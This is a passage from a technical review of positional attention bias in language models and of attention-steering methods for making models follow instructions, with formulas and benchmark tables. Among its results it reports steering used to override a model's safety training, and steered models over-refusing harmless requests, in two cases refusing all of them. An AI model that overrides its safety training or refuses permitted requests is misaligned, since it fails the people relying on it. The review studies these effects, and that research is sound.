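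Positional bias may be strongest in those early layers. Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, also assume that attention is the sum of a positional part and a content part, and they argue that position dominates in the early layers and content in the later ones. They reordered five retrieved documents to suit a model's attention curve, and accuracy was highest when the curve came from the earliest layers. This evidence is indirect, but if it is right, calibration corrects the half of the network where the bias is weaker.

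Yi and colleagues also found that the curve depends on how the prompt is formatted. They measured a U-shaped curve over documents in ten models. The U-shape disappeared when they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together. The bias therefore seems to apply to the first and last items of a visibly divided set. A curve measured for one layout may not hold for another, and the additive formula has no term for layout.

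A related subtraction on newer models also removed only part of the bias. In *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) swapped out the question and left the documents in place. They measured the attention that each document receives from the real question and subtracted what it receives when the question is just "N/A". Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, shuffled the documents to see how far this makes the ranking independent of their order. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which would be 1 if the order in the prompt made no difference. On a set of scientific claims, it rose as follows:

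| Model | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.285 | 0.485 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.292 | 0.437 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.253 | 0.428 |

These are clear improvements, but document order still changed the ranking a lot. On a second set, about nutrition and health, the values after subtraction were between 0.30 and 0.34.

Subtraction can also remove useful signal if the reference measurement captures anything besides position. Karypis and colleagues added long descriptions of the user to the prompts and kept them in the reference measurement, where "N/A" replaced the question. Even without the question, the model gave more attention to the documents that suited the user, so the subtraction removed that useful signal. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Gemma-3-4B scored 0.578 without subtraction, 0.275 with it, and 0.825 with subtraction when the description was left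 out of the reference measurement.

### Cost and newer models

Calibration needs about one extra forward pass (a run of the network over the input) for each position, because the dummy document has to be placed at every one. For 20 documents and a prompt of about 3,000 tokens, the model processes up to 60,000 additional tokens before it starts a short answer. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this overhead and describe their aim as scientific.

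The "N/A" method requires much less computation because it needs only two passes in total, however many documents there are. The question comes last in the prompt, so the second pass can reuse the computation for all the documents, and Chen and colleagues measured an overhead of about 30 percent. However, the method only ranks documents and doesn't change how the model processes them when it generates an answer.

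The additive formula makes the bias depend only on position, so a developer could in principle measure the bias curve once and store it. Similarly, Yi and colleagues measure a model's curve on about 400 example prompts and use it to decide where to put each document. Hsieh and colleagues report no test of a stored curve, and the effect of formatting is a reason to doubt that one would transfer between prompts with different layouts.

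Calibration matters less if the model has little bias to remove, and many newer models seem to have much less of it over short sets of documents. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* tests five positions with 20 documents in English. The largest accuracy gap between any two positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. With 500 questions, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. Before calibration, the gap on NaturalQuestions with 20 documents was 24.6 points for Vicuna and 21.6 for Tulu.

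These figures are only roughly comparable because the two tests used different questions. Still, Qwen3-1.7B has about a quarter as many parameters as Vicuna, and its gap is less than a third as large. This suggests that newer models improved because of how developers train them as well as their size.

Zehle and Aßenmacher report that the lost-in-the-middle effect and recency bias persist in modern models and make them use long contexts less effectively. Calibration might help, but it needs more extra passes as the number of documents grows, about 100 for a prompt with 100 documents. It also requires access to the attention weights, so developers who use a closed model such as GPT-5.2 through its maker's API can't apply it.

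### When the bias is useful

Hsieh and colleagues warn that positional bias may be beneficial, because for some tasks the start and end of the input matter most. For example, calibration lowered accuracy in only two of their cases, both with Vicuna on NaturalQuestions when the right document came first. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points with 10 documents and 5.5 points with 20.

Search systems usually try to put the best document first, so the right document is often first in practice, but the paper's averages count all three positions equally. With 20 documents, calibration lowered Vicuna's accuracy by 5.5 points when the right document was first and raised it by 8.9 points when it was in the middle. Calibration would therefore lower this model's overall accuracy if a search system put the right document first more than about 62 percent of the time and in the middle otherwise.

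Other methods exploit the bias instead of subtracting it. Yi and colleagues place the most relevant documents in the positions the model attends to most. *GOLD PANNING* (2025) queries a model repeatedly, updates an estimate of each document's relevance after every answer, and moves the most promising documents to the positions where the model's answers are most informative. It doesn't need access to the model's weights.

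Calibration keeps the total attention on the documents constant and only redistributes it among them. If a support assistant's long manual were divided into documents, calibration could help the model find the right page, but it would not directly change the attention on a rule outside those documents, such as "never quote a price". To raise the attention on that rule, a developer would have to treat the rules as the items to calibrate, or use one of the later corrections that work on other parts of the prompt.

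## What other corrections exist, and can any be applied to constraints?

Calibration rescales attention weights, while other methods correct positional bias by changing the input order, the model's internal vectors or its output probabilities. Researchers built all of these methods for documents or images. Some could plausibly be adapted to constraints, but no published experiment appears to subtract positional bias and then measure compliance with constraints.

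### Changing the order of the input

Attention sorting moves the documents a model attends to most to the end of the prompt. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, developed it for small open models that favour recent text. In prompts of up to 30,000 tokens, or about 180 documents, they found that documents near the end received the most attention. However, a document with the answer still received much more than a distractor in the same place. The method works as follows:

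1. Generate one token and measure the attention on each document, averaged over all layers and heads.
2. Reorder the documents so that the one with the most attention comes last.
3. Repeat up to five times, then generate the answer from the final order.

One sort may not be enough. In this invented example, a distractor receives 1, 2, 4 or 8 units of attention depending on its position, and the relevant document R receives 2.5 times as much as a distractor would in the same place:

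| Order | Attention on each document |
|---|---|
| R, A, B, C | 2.5, 2, 4, 8 |
| A, R, B, C | 1, 5, 4, 8 |
| A, B, R, C | 1, 2, 10, 8 |
| A, B, C, R | 1, 2, 4, 20 |

R needs three sorts to reach the end. If relevance multiplied R's attention by only 1.5, R would receive less attention than A in the first row and would never move.

Repeated sorting more than doubled accuracy at 30,000 tokens for two models that had no special training on long question-answering prompts. A Llama-2 model with that training gained little after two sorts and matched Claude-2. The distractors were random, though, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that sorting might also promote distractors that look relevant.

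AttnRank, a method by Yi and colleagues, puts the most relevant documents in the positions where a model attends most. It finds those positions once, rather than for every prompt, by measuring the attention from the question's tokens to each document position. A search system then ranks the documents for each new question.

The table shows accuracy with five documents, averaged over ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Both sets of questions require facts from more than one document.

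| Order of the documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57% | 32.75% |
| Best first | 42.63% | 32.85% |
| Best at the two ends | 42.85% | 32.10% |
| Best last | 43.55% | 34.50% |
| AttnRank | 44.72% | 34.72% |

AttnRank did best on average, but putting the best document last achieved about half of AttnRank's gain over random order on HotpotQA and nearly all of it on the other dataset. Yi and colleagues say that AttnRank consistently equals or beats that order, but it did worse in four of their 20 comparisons.

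### Scaling one channel of the hidden states

A token's hidden state is the vector that a layer holds for it, and each entry in the vector is a channel. Because of the causal mask, a late token's hidden state mixes in more earlier text than an early token's does, so hidden states contain some information about position.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, tested whether this trace contributes to the bias. They gave Mistral-7B a list of key-value pairs to search. In layers 2 to 8, they stopped the tokens of the correct pair from attending to anything before that pair. Attention on the pair then rose in layers 15 to 20, and a correct pair in the middle received almost as much as one at the start. They left the mask and the position encoding unchanged in those later layers, so the effect must have reached them through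 the hidden states.

Their correction looks for one channel whose value rises or falls steadily with position. The search averages the hidden states over 2,000 random strings, keeps the ten smoothest such channels, and tries each on 100 key-value lookups. It also chooses a factor *s* from 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The model then multiplies the chosen channel by *s* before it computes the last token's attention:

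$$\tilde q_{\text{last}} = W_Q\,\tilde h_{\text{last}}, \qquad \tilde k_j = W_K\,\tilde h_j$$

*h* with a tilde is a hidden state after scaling, and the two matrices turn hidden states into queries and keys. The method leaves the values and the attention of every other token unchanged. It applies only to middle layers, such as layers 10 to 25 of 32, because changes in the first or last layers made the output unstable.

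On the document test with 20 passages, average accuracy over five positions rose for all eight models. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Right document first | 10th | 20th | Average of five positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.4 → 33.6% | 30.6 → 40.6% | 38.2 → 51.8% | 31.3 → 40.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 70.4 → 63.8% | 46.8 → 53.6% | 47.8 → 55.6% | 53.1 → 56.4% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 72.4 → 67.4% | 52.2 → 53.6% | 54.4 → 59.4% | 56.8 → 58.3% |
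| Mistral-7B | 57.2 → 61.2% | 61.2 → 63.2% | 62.6 → 64.0% | 59.5 → 60.9% |

Vicuna and Qwen1.5 lost accuracy when the right document came first, much as Vicuna did under calibration. On key-value lookups, MPT-30B's average rose from 50.7 to 65.9 percent. Llama-2-13B's average fell from 71.0 to 53.9 percent, even though the search had chosen the channel on the same kind of task. Yu and colleagues also note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are nearly perfect at such lookups, so the method may have little left to improve there.

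### Correcting the output

Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Attention Divergence*, correct the model's answer probabilities. In their task, a model that accepts images receives a caption and several numbered pictures, and must give the number of the picture that matches the caption. Bias toward certain positions can be extreme. With eight pictures, LLaVA-OneVision chose the seventh about 49 percent of the time and never chose the fourth.

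The method needs five calibration examples and rotates the pictures so that the right one appears at every position. From these runs it estimates the average attention on each position and a table *B*, in which *B*(*j* | *k*) is the bias towards answering *j* when the right picture is at *k*. For a new prompt, it divides the attention on each picture by the average for that position and converts the results into probabilities π that each picture is the right one. It then divides the model's answer probabilities by the bias it expects:

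$$P_{\text{corrected}}(j) \propto \frac{P(j)}{\sum_k \pi_k\, B(j \mid k)}$$

Suppose the model gives picture 1 a probability of 60 percent and picture 2 a probability of 40 percent, while the corrected attention puts 80 percent on picture 2. Suppose also that the bias is 50 to 50 when picture 1 is right, and 80 to 20 in favour of picture 1 when picture 2 is right. The expected bias is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 towards picture 1 and 0.26 towards picture 2. Dividing the model's probabilities by these values and rescaling them to add up to 100 percent gives picture 2 about 65 percent and picture 1 about 35 percent.

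Xian and colleagues tested each part of the method on sets of four similar pictures, where guessing would score 25 percent:

| How LLaVA-OneVision's answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer | 49.6% |
| The picture with the most attention | 42.4% |
| The same, after correcting attention for position | 64.4% |
| Full correction of the output | 71.1% |

Xian and colleagues argue that the model often attends to the right picture but names the wrong one. The table only partly supports this, because uncorrected attention was less accurate than the model's own answer.

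### Cost and access

| Method | Extra computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sorting | One to five passes for every prompt | Attention weights |
| AttnRank | About 400 example prompts, once | Attention weights, for the measurement only |
| Channel scaling | A search of about ten minutes, once, then slightly slower answers | Hidden states and the attention code |
| Output correction | Five examples at every position, once; total time up 18% with four pictures and 44% with twelve | Attention weights and answer probabilities |

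Sorting requires much less computation than the previous section's calibration when there are many documents. For 180 documents totaling 30,000 tokens, five sorts process 150,000 extra tokens, while testing a dummy document at every position would process about 5.4 million.

AttnRank's first step reads the model's attention weights, although Yi and colleagues describe the method as treating the model as a black box. A developer without access to those weights can still put the best document last.

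### What changes when the spans are constraints?

The case for applying these methods to constraints rests on reasoning rather than results. The main difference is that constraints mostly don't compete with each other the way documents do. If one passage out of twenty contains the answer, the model can ignore the rest, but the support assistant may have to follow all fifteen of its rules in the same reply.

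This makes attention sorting a poor fit for constraints. Low attention suggests that a passage in a document is irrelevant, but for a constraint it may be the fault that needs correcting, and sorting would move the neglected rule even further from the end. AttnRank is easier to adapt because the developer could replace the search system's ranking with one based on each rule's importance or how often the model breaks it.

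The softmax in Hsieh and colleagues' calibration causes a related problem by magnifying small differences in attention. If fifteen rules have equal calibrated attention, each gets 6.7 percent of the total. If a customer asks about refunds and the refund rule exceeds the others by 0.0001, then at the published temperature it gets 35 percent and the others get 4.7 percent each. If it exceeds them by 0.0002, it gets 80 percent and the others get 1.5 percent each. In that second case, a rule such as "Never quote a price" would lose more than three quarters of its attention in a reply about money.

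A better version for constraints would correct for position and leave out the softmax. For token *i* of the rule at position *k*, it could divide the attention weight by the attention on a neutral rule in the same place:

$$a'_{k,i} = C\,\frac{a_{k,i}}{\text{Attn}(\text{neutral},k)}$$

The constant *C* keeps the total attention on the rules unchanged. In the previous section's three-document example, the new values would be 0.31, 0.50 and 0.31 thousandths, compared with 0.17, 0.83 and 0.14 from the softmax. The middle item would get twice its original attention, and the other two would keep most of theirs.

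The correction should probably also have an adjustable strength. Evidence comes from dense retrieval, in which a search system compresses each passage into one vector. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, divided passages into blocks and gave the blocks equal attention in half of the layers. For the model BGE-M3, this raised the search score for information near the end of a passage from 71.9 to 77.2 but lowered it near the beginning from 88.8 to 77.3. Averaging the original and equalised weights gave 75.5 near the end and 86.6 near the beginning, which kept most of the gain with a much smaller loss.

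An irrelevant document is easy to write, but it is less clear what a neutral rule would be. A sentence such as "Rule 8: no requirement" may attract attention because it is odd, and a real rule such as "write in full sentences" has content of its own. Replacing the customer's message with "N/A", as Chen and colleagues do for documents, would measure the wrong thing, because the model should attend to a standing rule whatever the customer asks, and the subtraction would remove that attention.

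Rotation avoids the need for a neutral rule. If each rule appears once at every list rank, the average attention at a rank doesn't depend on which rule is there. For the shop's 6,000-token prompt, this takes fifteen passes, or 90,000 tokens, per sample message, and 450,000 tokens for five sample messages. The shop would need to do this only once per version of its system prompt, whereas sets of retrieved documents change with every question, so the rotation would have to be repeated each time.

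Splitting the prompt into spans is also harder. Documents usually have labels and clear boundaries, but "never quote a price, except from the catalogue, and then in euros" contains several requirements in one sentence. If the next rule begins "in that case", separating the two by sorting or rotation changes their meaning. Peysakhovich and Lerer raise the same objection for long prompts in general, since many do not consist of parts that can be reordered. Averages over rules of about 20 tokens are also noisier than averages over passages of 100, and the number and line break before a rule may receive a large part of its attention.

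Hsieh and colleagues measure attention at the first token of a short answer. The price rule may not matter until 150 tokens into a reply, so a correction for it would have to use attention averaged over many answer tokens, or change as the reply grows.

Channel scaling is the simplest method to try because it needs neither spans nor a neutral rule. A developer could run the same search using a test that places one rule at several depths. But in Vicuna and Qwen1.5, the method lowered accuracy for information at the start of the input, where the rules in a system prompt usually appear.

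Output correction hardly transfers to constraints, because it needs a fixed list of possible answers, such as the numbers of four pictures, and a free-text reply has no such list. At most, it could help with a preliminary step in which the model picks the numbered rule that applies to a message.

### The nearest test on instructions

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tests an attention correction on how well models adhere to instructions, but it corrects for the length of the answer and not for a place in the middle. If attention is even, a prompt of *P* tokens has a share of *P*/(*P* + *t*) after the model has generated *t* tokens. Adding the natural logarithm of *t* to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens multiplies their weights by *t* before the softmax rescales them:

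$$\frac{P}{P+t} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{Pt}{Pt+t} = \frac{P}{P+1}$$

With this correction, the prompt's share of attention no longer shrinks as the answer grows. But for a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 900, the correction raises that share from 10 to 99 percent, which would leave almost no attention for the answer's own text.

A mild version of this correction increased adherence and made the model only slightly worse at predicting text, but the model also began to echo its instructions. Adherence also tended to rise in conversations with several turns. A constant boost of the same average size worked just as well, so Xiang attributes the benefit to the extra attention and not to the boost's growth with length.

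A test of positional correction on constraints would also need to compare a boost fitted to each rule's position with an equal boost to every rule. If boosting all fifteen rules equally raised compliance with rule eight just as much, there would be no reason to estimate the bias curve.

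## Does raising attention to an instruction make the model follow it?

Usually it does, if the increase is moderate. In tests on open models with up to 72 billion parameters, raising the attention mass on an instruction made the models follow it more often, although the size of the gain is disputed. Too large an increase makes the answers worse and can lead a model to ignore the question altogether. None of the tests put a constraint in the middle of a long prompt.

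Attention steering raises the attention mass on a span of text that the user marks, regardless of where the span is or why its attention mass was low. Unlike calibration, it needs no estimate of positional bias.

### Three formulas

Suppose an attention head gives an instruction 5 percent of its attention, and the goal is 20 percent. If *p* is the instruction's share, multiplying its exponentials in the softmax by *m* changes the share to

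$$p' = \frac{mp}{mp + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{p'(1-p)}{p(1-p')} = \frac{0.20 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.80} = 4.75$$

Adding the natural logarithm of 4.75, about 1.56, to each of the instruction's scores has the same effect. Multiplying by 4 would not be enough, because increasing the instruction's part also increases the total.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which lowers the weights of all the other tokens in selected heads. For a set *S* of marked tokens:

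$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \text{ is in } S \\ \alpha\, a_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*C* makes the weights add up to 1 again. The published setting is α = 0.01, which has the same effect as multiplying the instruction's weights by 100. To reach 20 percent in the example, α would have to be 0.21.

SpotLight, from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, works in every head and layer. It measures the instruction's current mass ψ at each step and changes the scores *s* only if ψ is below a target:

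$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \ln\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi_i} \quad \text{for } j \text{ in } S$$

In the example, the formula multiplies by 4 instead of 4.75, so the instruction ends up with 17.4 percent. The formula always falls a little short of its target. With a target of 20 percent, the result is at least 16.7 percent.

InstABoost is the simplest of the three. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add the same constant *B* to the instruction's scores in every head and layer:

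$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + B \quad \text{for } j \text{ in } S$$

With *B* = 1.56, this gives exactly 20 percent in the example, but other heads start from other values and end up elsewhere:

| Share before steering | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, target 20% | InstABoost, *B* = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 5% | 84% | 17% | 20% |
| 20% | 96% | 20% | 54% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% | 76% |

SpotLight makes the amount of attention given to the instruction more even across heads. InstABoost mostly increases attention in heads that already attend to the instruction. PASTA gives the instruction at least half of the attention in every row of the attention matrix, which may be why it works only in selected heads.

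### The original experiments

To choose those heads, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept those that did well on all four. They then tested LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, two models without instruction training. In the two instruction tasks, each prompt contained a short biography and ended with the marked instruction, which was either to give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, or to replace "he" and "she" with "they".

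| Model | Method | Valid JSON | Right occupation in the JSON | Pronouns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | No steering | 60.0% | 54.9% | 71.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | Three worked examples in the prompt | 84.9% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | 88.2% | 49.1% | 83.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | PASTA, heads chosen on all tasks | 96.6% | 85.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-J | No steering | 28.8% | 25.1% | 39.9% |
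| GPT-J | Three worked examples in the prompt | 84.2% | 72.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-J | PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | 46.7% | 34.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-J | PASTA, heads chosen on all tasks | 91.5% | 18.6% | 93.0% |

These are large gains in compliance, but the last row shows that they came with a loss of accuracy. GPT-J produced valid JSON in 91.5 percent of cases, but about four out of five of those answers named the wrong occupation.

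PASTA also helped more when the instruction worked poorly without it. Rephrasing the instruction raised GPT-J's rate of valid JSON from 28.8 to 63.3 percent without any steering. Steering with PASTA added 63 percentage points with the original wording but only 14 with the rephrased one.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven instruction-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using a target of 10 percent throughout. They rewrote the prompts of IFEval, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, so that the constraints formed a separate list after the task, and marked the list. SpotLight raised the compliance rate by 6 to 9 points in every model, while PASTA changed it by −2 to +2 points. On Harada and colleagues' prompts with ten constraints each, SpotLight gained 7 to 10 points. For example, the share of single constraints that Llama-3.1-8B met rose from 59 to 69 percent, and the share of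 its answers that met all ten rose from 16 to 23 percent.

The paper also finds that steering every head works better than steering one head or one layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that steering every head was worse than not steering at all. The results probably differ because the steering strengths differ. A target of 10 percent leaves about 90 percent of the attention for the rest of the text, while PASTA's setting would leave very little in any head that already attends to the instruction.

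InstABoost's tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 15 tasks, most of them about the tone or content of the whole answer, such as expressing sadness or adopting a persona. The instruction always came first. The table shows the share of successful answers, averaged over each group of tasks:

| Tasks | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
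| Emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Question answering | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Overriding safety training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |

InstABoost clearly improved on the plain instruction in three of the five groups, though Guardieiro and colleagues say it does so consistently. The last group is weak evidence that success depended on attention to the instruction, because adding a random vector to the model's hidden states succeeded 82.5 percent of the time.

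### A test by a competing team

In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared PASTA and SpotLight with their own method, DIRECTER. They tested the methods with Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval and on school maths problems with a required answer format.

| Method | IFEval constraints met | Maths: right format | Maths: right answer |
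|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 81.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Instruction between asterisks | 82.1% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 82.2% | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 75.5% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, α = 0.1 | 83.4% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 71.3% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 83.6% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 84.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |

Kang and Kim call the 30 percent target SpotLight's official setting, but the SpotLight paper uses 10 percent in all its main tests, so 10 percent is the fairer comparison. At that target, Kang and Kim measured a gain of 2.1 points on IFEval. Venkateswaran and Contractor reported a gain of 7 points for the same model, benchmark and target.

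The starting points differ even more. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B met 55 percent of the constraints in the SpotLight paper and 81.5 percent in Kang and Kim's tests. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured 82.4 percent in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. Something in the SpotLight set-up, perhaps the rewritten prompts or their formatting, seems to have lowered the model's score, which reached only 62 percent even with steering. Steering may therefore have compensated for a weak set-up, much as PASTA's gains were largest with the worst wording. Kang and Kim measured a loss of 1.1 points with Qwen2.5-3B, the model for which the SpotLight paper reports its largest gain on IFEval.

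Kang and Kim had an interest in DIRECTER doing well, but they also chose the PASTA and SpotLight settings that scored best on IFEval, which should favour those methods on that benchmark. A realistic estimate is therefore a gain of a few points for a model that already follows most constraints. For the maths format, worked examples in the prompt did as well as any steering method and needed no access to the model's attention.

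### When the boost is too strong

The trade-off between emphasis and answer quality is clearest in the maths columns. Raising SpotLight's target from 10 to 30 percent improved correct formatting by about three points but lowered correct answers by about 41 points. At 30 percent, the model formatted nearly every answer as asked but got most of the maths problems wrong.

In Guardieiro and colleagues' tests, raising SpotLight's target too far produced fluent answers that didn't address the question. Asked to define art while expressing sadness, the model gave a sad but relevant answer with the target at 20 percent. At 40 percent, it wrote about being sad and never mentioned art. Answers with InstABoost stayed relevant even when it multiplied the instruction's attention weights by 19.

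Their theory explains both the benefit and the damage. It treats a layer of the network as a set of if-then rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the prompt. Suppose *m* instruction rules and *k* other rules apply at some step. After a boost of *B*, the shares of attention are

$$\text{each instruction rule: } \frac{e^B}{m e^B + k}, \qquad \text{each other rule: } \frac{1}{m e^B + k}$$

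The other text must now be stronger by a factor of (*m*e^*B* + *k*)/(*m* + *k*) to override the instruction. With one instruction rule, nine others and a boost that multiplies weights by 20, that factor is 2.9. Each of the other rules falls from 10 percent of the attention to 3.4 percent. If one of them holds information required for the answer, such as the customer's question, it may become too weak to have any effect.

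Guardieiro and colleagues' claim that boosting makes the instruction exponentially harder to override holds only when instruction rules are a sizeable part of all the rules that apply. In this example, the protection grows by a factor of 2.9, not 20. The theory also assumes that attention falls almost entirely on the rules that apply, which Guardieiro and colleagues checked only in a small network trained on logic puzzles. In that network, a stronger boost did make the rules harder to override, and ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent.

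Raising attention to a conditional rule can also make the model apply it where it shouldn't. Venkateswaran and Contractor told models to refuse harmful requests and tested them on both harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded dangerous. As the attention target rose, models refused more of the harmful requests and answered fewer of the harmless ones. With PASTA, two of the seven models refused every harmless request in one of the tests. SpotLight stops adding attention once the instruction has enough, but *The Safety Operator* (2026) points out that such methods cannot reduce an instruction's effect below its normal level when it causes a false refusal.

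DIRECTER limits the damage from steering by checking each token. It multiplies the instruction's keys by 100 and computes the next token. It accepts that token only if the unsteered model gave it at least half the probability of its most likely token. Otherwise it steers half as many layers and tries again, until it finds an acceptable token or stops steering for that step. Adding the same check to PASTA and SpotLight improved both.

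One of Kang and Kim's controls suggests that part of DIRECTER's gain has little to do with the instruction. On IFEval, DIRECTER raised the average of the per-constraint and all-at-once scores from 77.5 to 81.8 percent. When it scaled random prompt tokens instead, the average still rose to 79.2 ± 1.1 percent.

### Where the instruction stood

Every experiment with an instruction put it near one end of the prompt, or did not report results by position:

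| Experiment | Place of the marked instruction |
|---|---|
| PASTA | At the end |
| InstABoost | At the start |
| SpotLight, IFEval | After a short task |
| SpotLight, refusals | Before or after the user's request |
| SpotLight, conversations | At the start, or repeated at every turn |
| DIRECTER, varied prompts | Four different layouts, reported only as an average |

The test closest to a buried constraint used 300 conversations, each with five turns and five constraints. When the constraints appeared only at the start, average accuracy fell over the conversation by 18.2 percent without steering and by 9.3 percent with SpotLight. So steering can help when a constraint gets further from the answer, at least over five turns.

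Results on longer prompts are mixed. Kang and Kim also used LIFBench, a long-prompt benchmark that puts its instruction at the end. SpotLight with a target of 10 percent gained 2.2 points on single documents but lost about two points each on lists and on sets of documents.

Some evidence comes from the middle of long inputs, but it concerns finding facts rather than following instructions. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, repeated the lost-in-the-middle test and marked the middle of the input. They report that this inverted the U-shaped accuracy curve, so the model did best when the relevant fact was in the middle. The method evidently works there, but a user who marks the right part of the input has already done some of the searching.

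Steering has worked with instructions at the start and end of a prompt, so it probably has some effect on those in the middle too. But boosting attention to a rule can't change how the model processes the text before it, because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. If the shop's rules stood halfway through its manual, the model would process the first half without any information from rule eight, however strong the boost.

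### Using it in practice

Like calibration, steering is not possible with closed models behind an API. Marking the instruction with asterisks is the obvious substitute, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score by less than a point and lowered the scores of three Qwen models by about two points each.

Speed is a second obstacle. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention save memory by never storing the full table of attention weights. For the shop's 6,000 tokens, that table would have 36 million entries per head. PASTA and SpotLight both read or change the weights, so they normally need slower code. Zeng, Lee and colleagues measured 24.7 milliseconds per token with attention steering and 10.3 without. The SpotLight paper reports that answers took 3 to 33 percent longer, but its baseline did not use optimisations like FlashAttention. PASTA also has to search for suitable heads, which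 takes about four million test runs for LLaMA-7B (1,024 heads on 4,000 examples).

Newer methods avoid this by changing the inputs to the attention calculation. Li and colleagues strengthen the parts of a marked token's key that signal relevance, which added 0.03 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.03 for PASTA. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) extends the idea to values. InstABoost could in principle use fast code too, because its boost is a constant. The same scores result from adding one entry to each query and key vector, set to 1 in every query, *B*√*d* in marked keys and 0 in other keys.

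The right strength also depends on the prompt's length. If attention were spread evenly over the shop's prompt, rule eight would get about 0.08 percent of it. InstABoost's strongest setting, a factor of 20, would raise that to 1.6 percent. SpotLight with a target of 10 percent would multiply the rule's weights by 120. A strength chosen on short prompts may therefore be far too weak or too strong for a long one.

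Attention adds up to 100 percent, so the shop cannot give 10 percent to each of fifteen rules. It could mark the whole list as one span, but all three methods multiply the attention on every marked token by the same factor within a head. If rule eight had half as much attention as rule one, it would still have half as much afterwards. Steering the list would give the rules more attention relative to the manual but would not remove any dip in the middle of the list. To remove the dip, each rule would need its own factor, and choosing those factors again requires an estimate of the bias.

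V-Steer, a method from Zeng, Lee and colleagues, avoids the competition for attention by scaling value vectors instead of attention weights. In heads that favour the wrong span, it multiplies the value vectors of the span the model should follow by 3.5 and those of the conflicting span by 0.25. They tested it on prompts where the user's message contradicts the system prompt, for example about the language of the reply. Without steering, models followed the system prompt less than 18 percent of the time. Attention steering raised this to between 58 and 79 percent, and V-Steer raised it to between 70 and 92 percent with almost no loss of speed.

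V-Steer also has side effects. When the two instructions agreed, it lowered the average score by two points and two safety scores by about eight. A cruder version that marked the entire system prompt and user message lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 66.1 to 57.6 percent. A milder setting lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points and still raised obedience to the system prompt from 6.8 to 60.6 percent. But these tests required the model to follow one instruction over another, while the shop needs it to follow all fifteen rules at once.

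## Does low attention explain why a constraint is ignored?

No published experiment appears to show that low attention explains why a model ignores a constraint. The explanation depends on three claims: a constraint in the middle of a prompt gets less attention, less attention gives it less influence on the answer, and less influence makes the model break it. Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from tests with documents rather than constraints. Attention and influence are only loosely related, and the main study linking influence to compliance uses a measure that depends partly on whether the model complied.

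### Influence and compliance

Zeng and colleagues measured how much each constraint influenced the answers of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using 200 sampled prompts and three orders: hard first, easy first and mixed. They define the importance of an instruction token *x* for an answer token *y* as the probability that *y* loses when *x* is missing:

$$I_{x,y} = p(y \mid \text{all earlier text}) - p(y \mid \text{all earlier text without } x)$$

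Removing every token in turn would take too many runs, so they approximate the difference with a gradient, which measures how quickly the probability changes when the input vector of *x* changes slightly. They then rescale the values so that the most important instruction token for each answer token scores 10. A constraint's importance is the sum over its own tokens, averaged over the *N* tokens of the answer:

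$$S_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\sum_{x \in C} \frac{10\, I_{x,y}}{\max_{x'} I_{x',y}}$$

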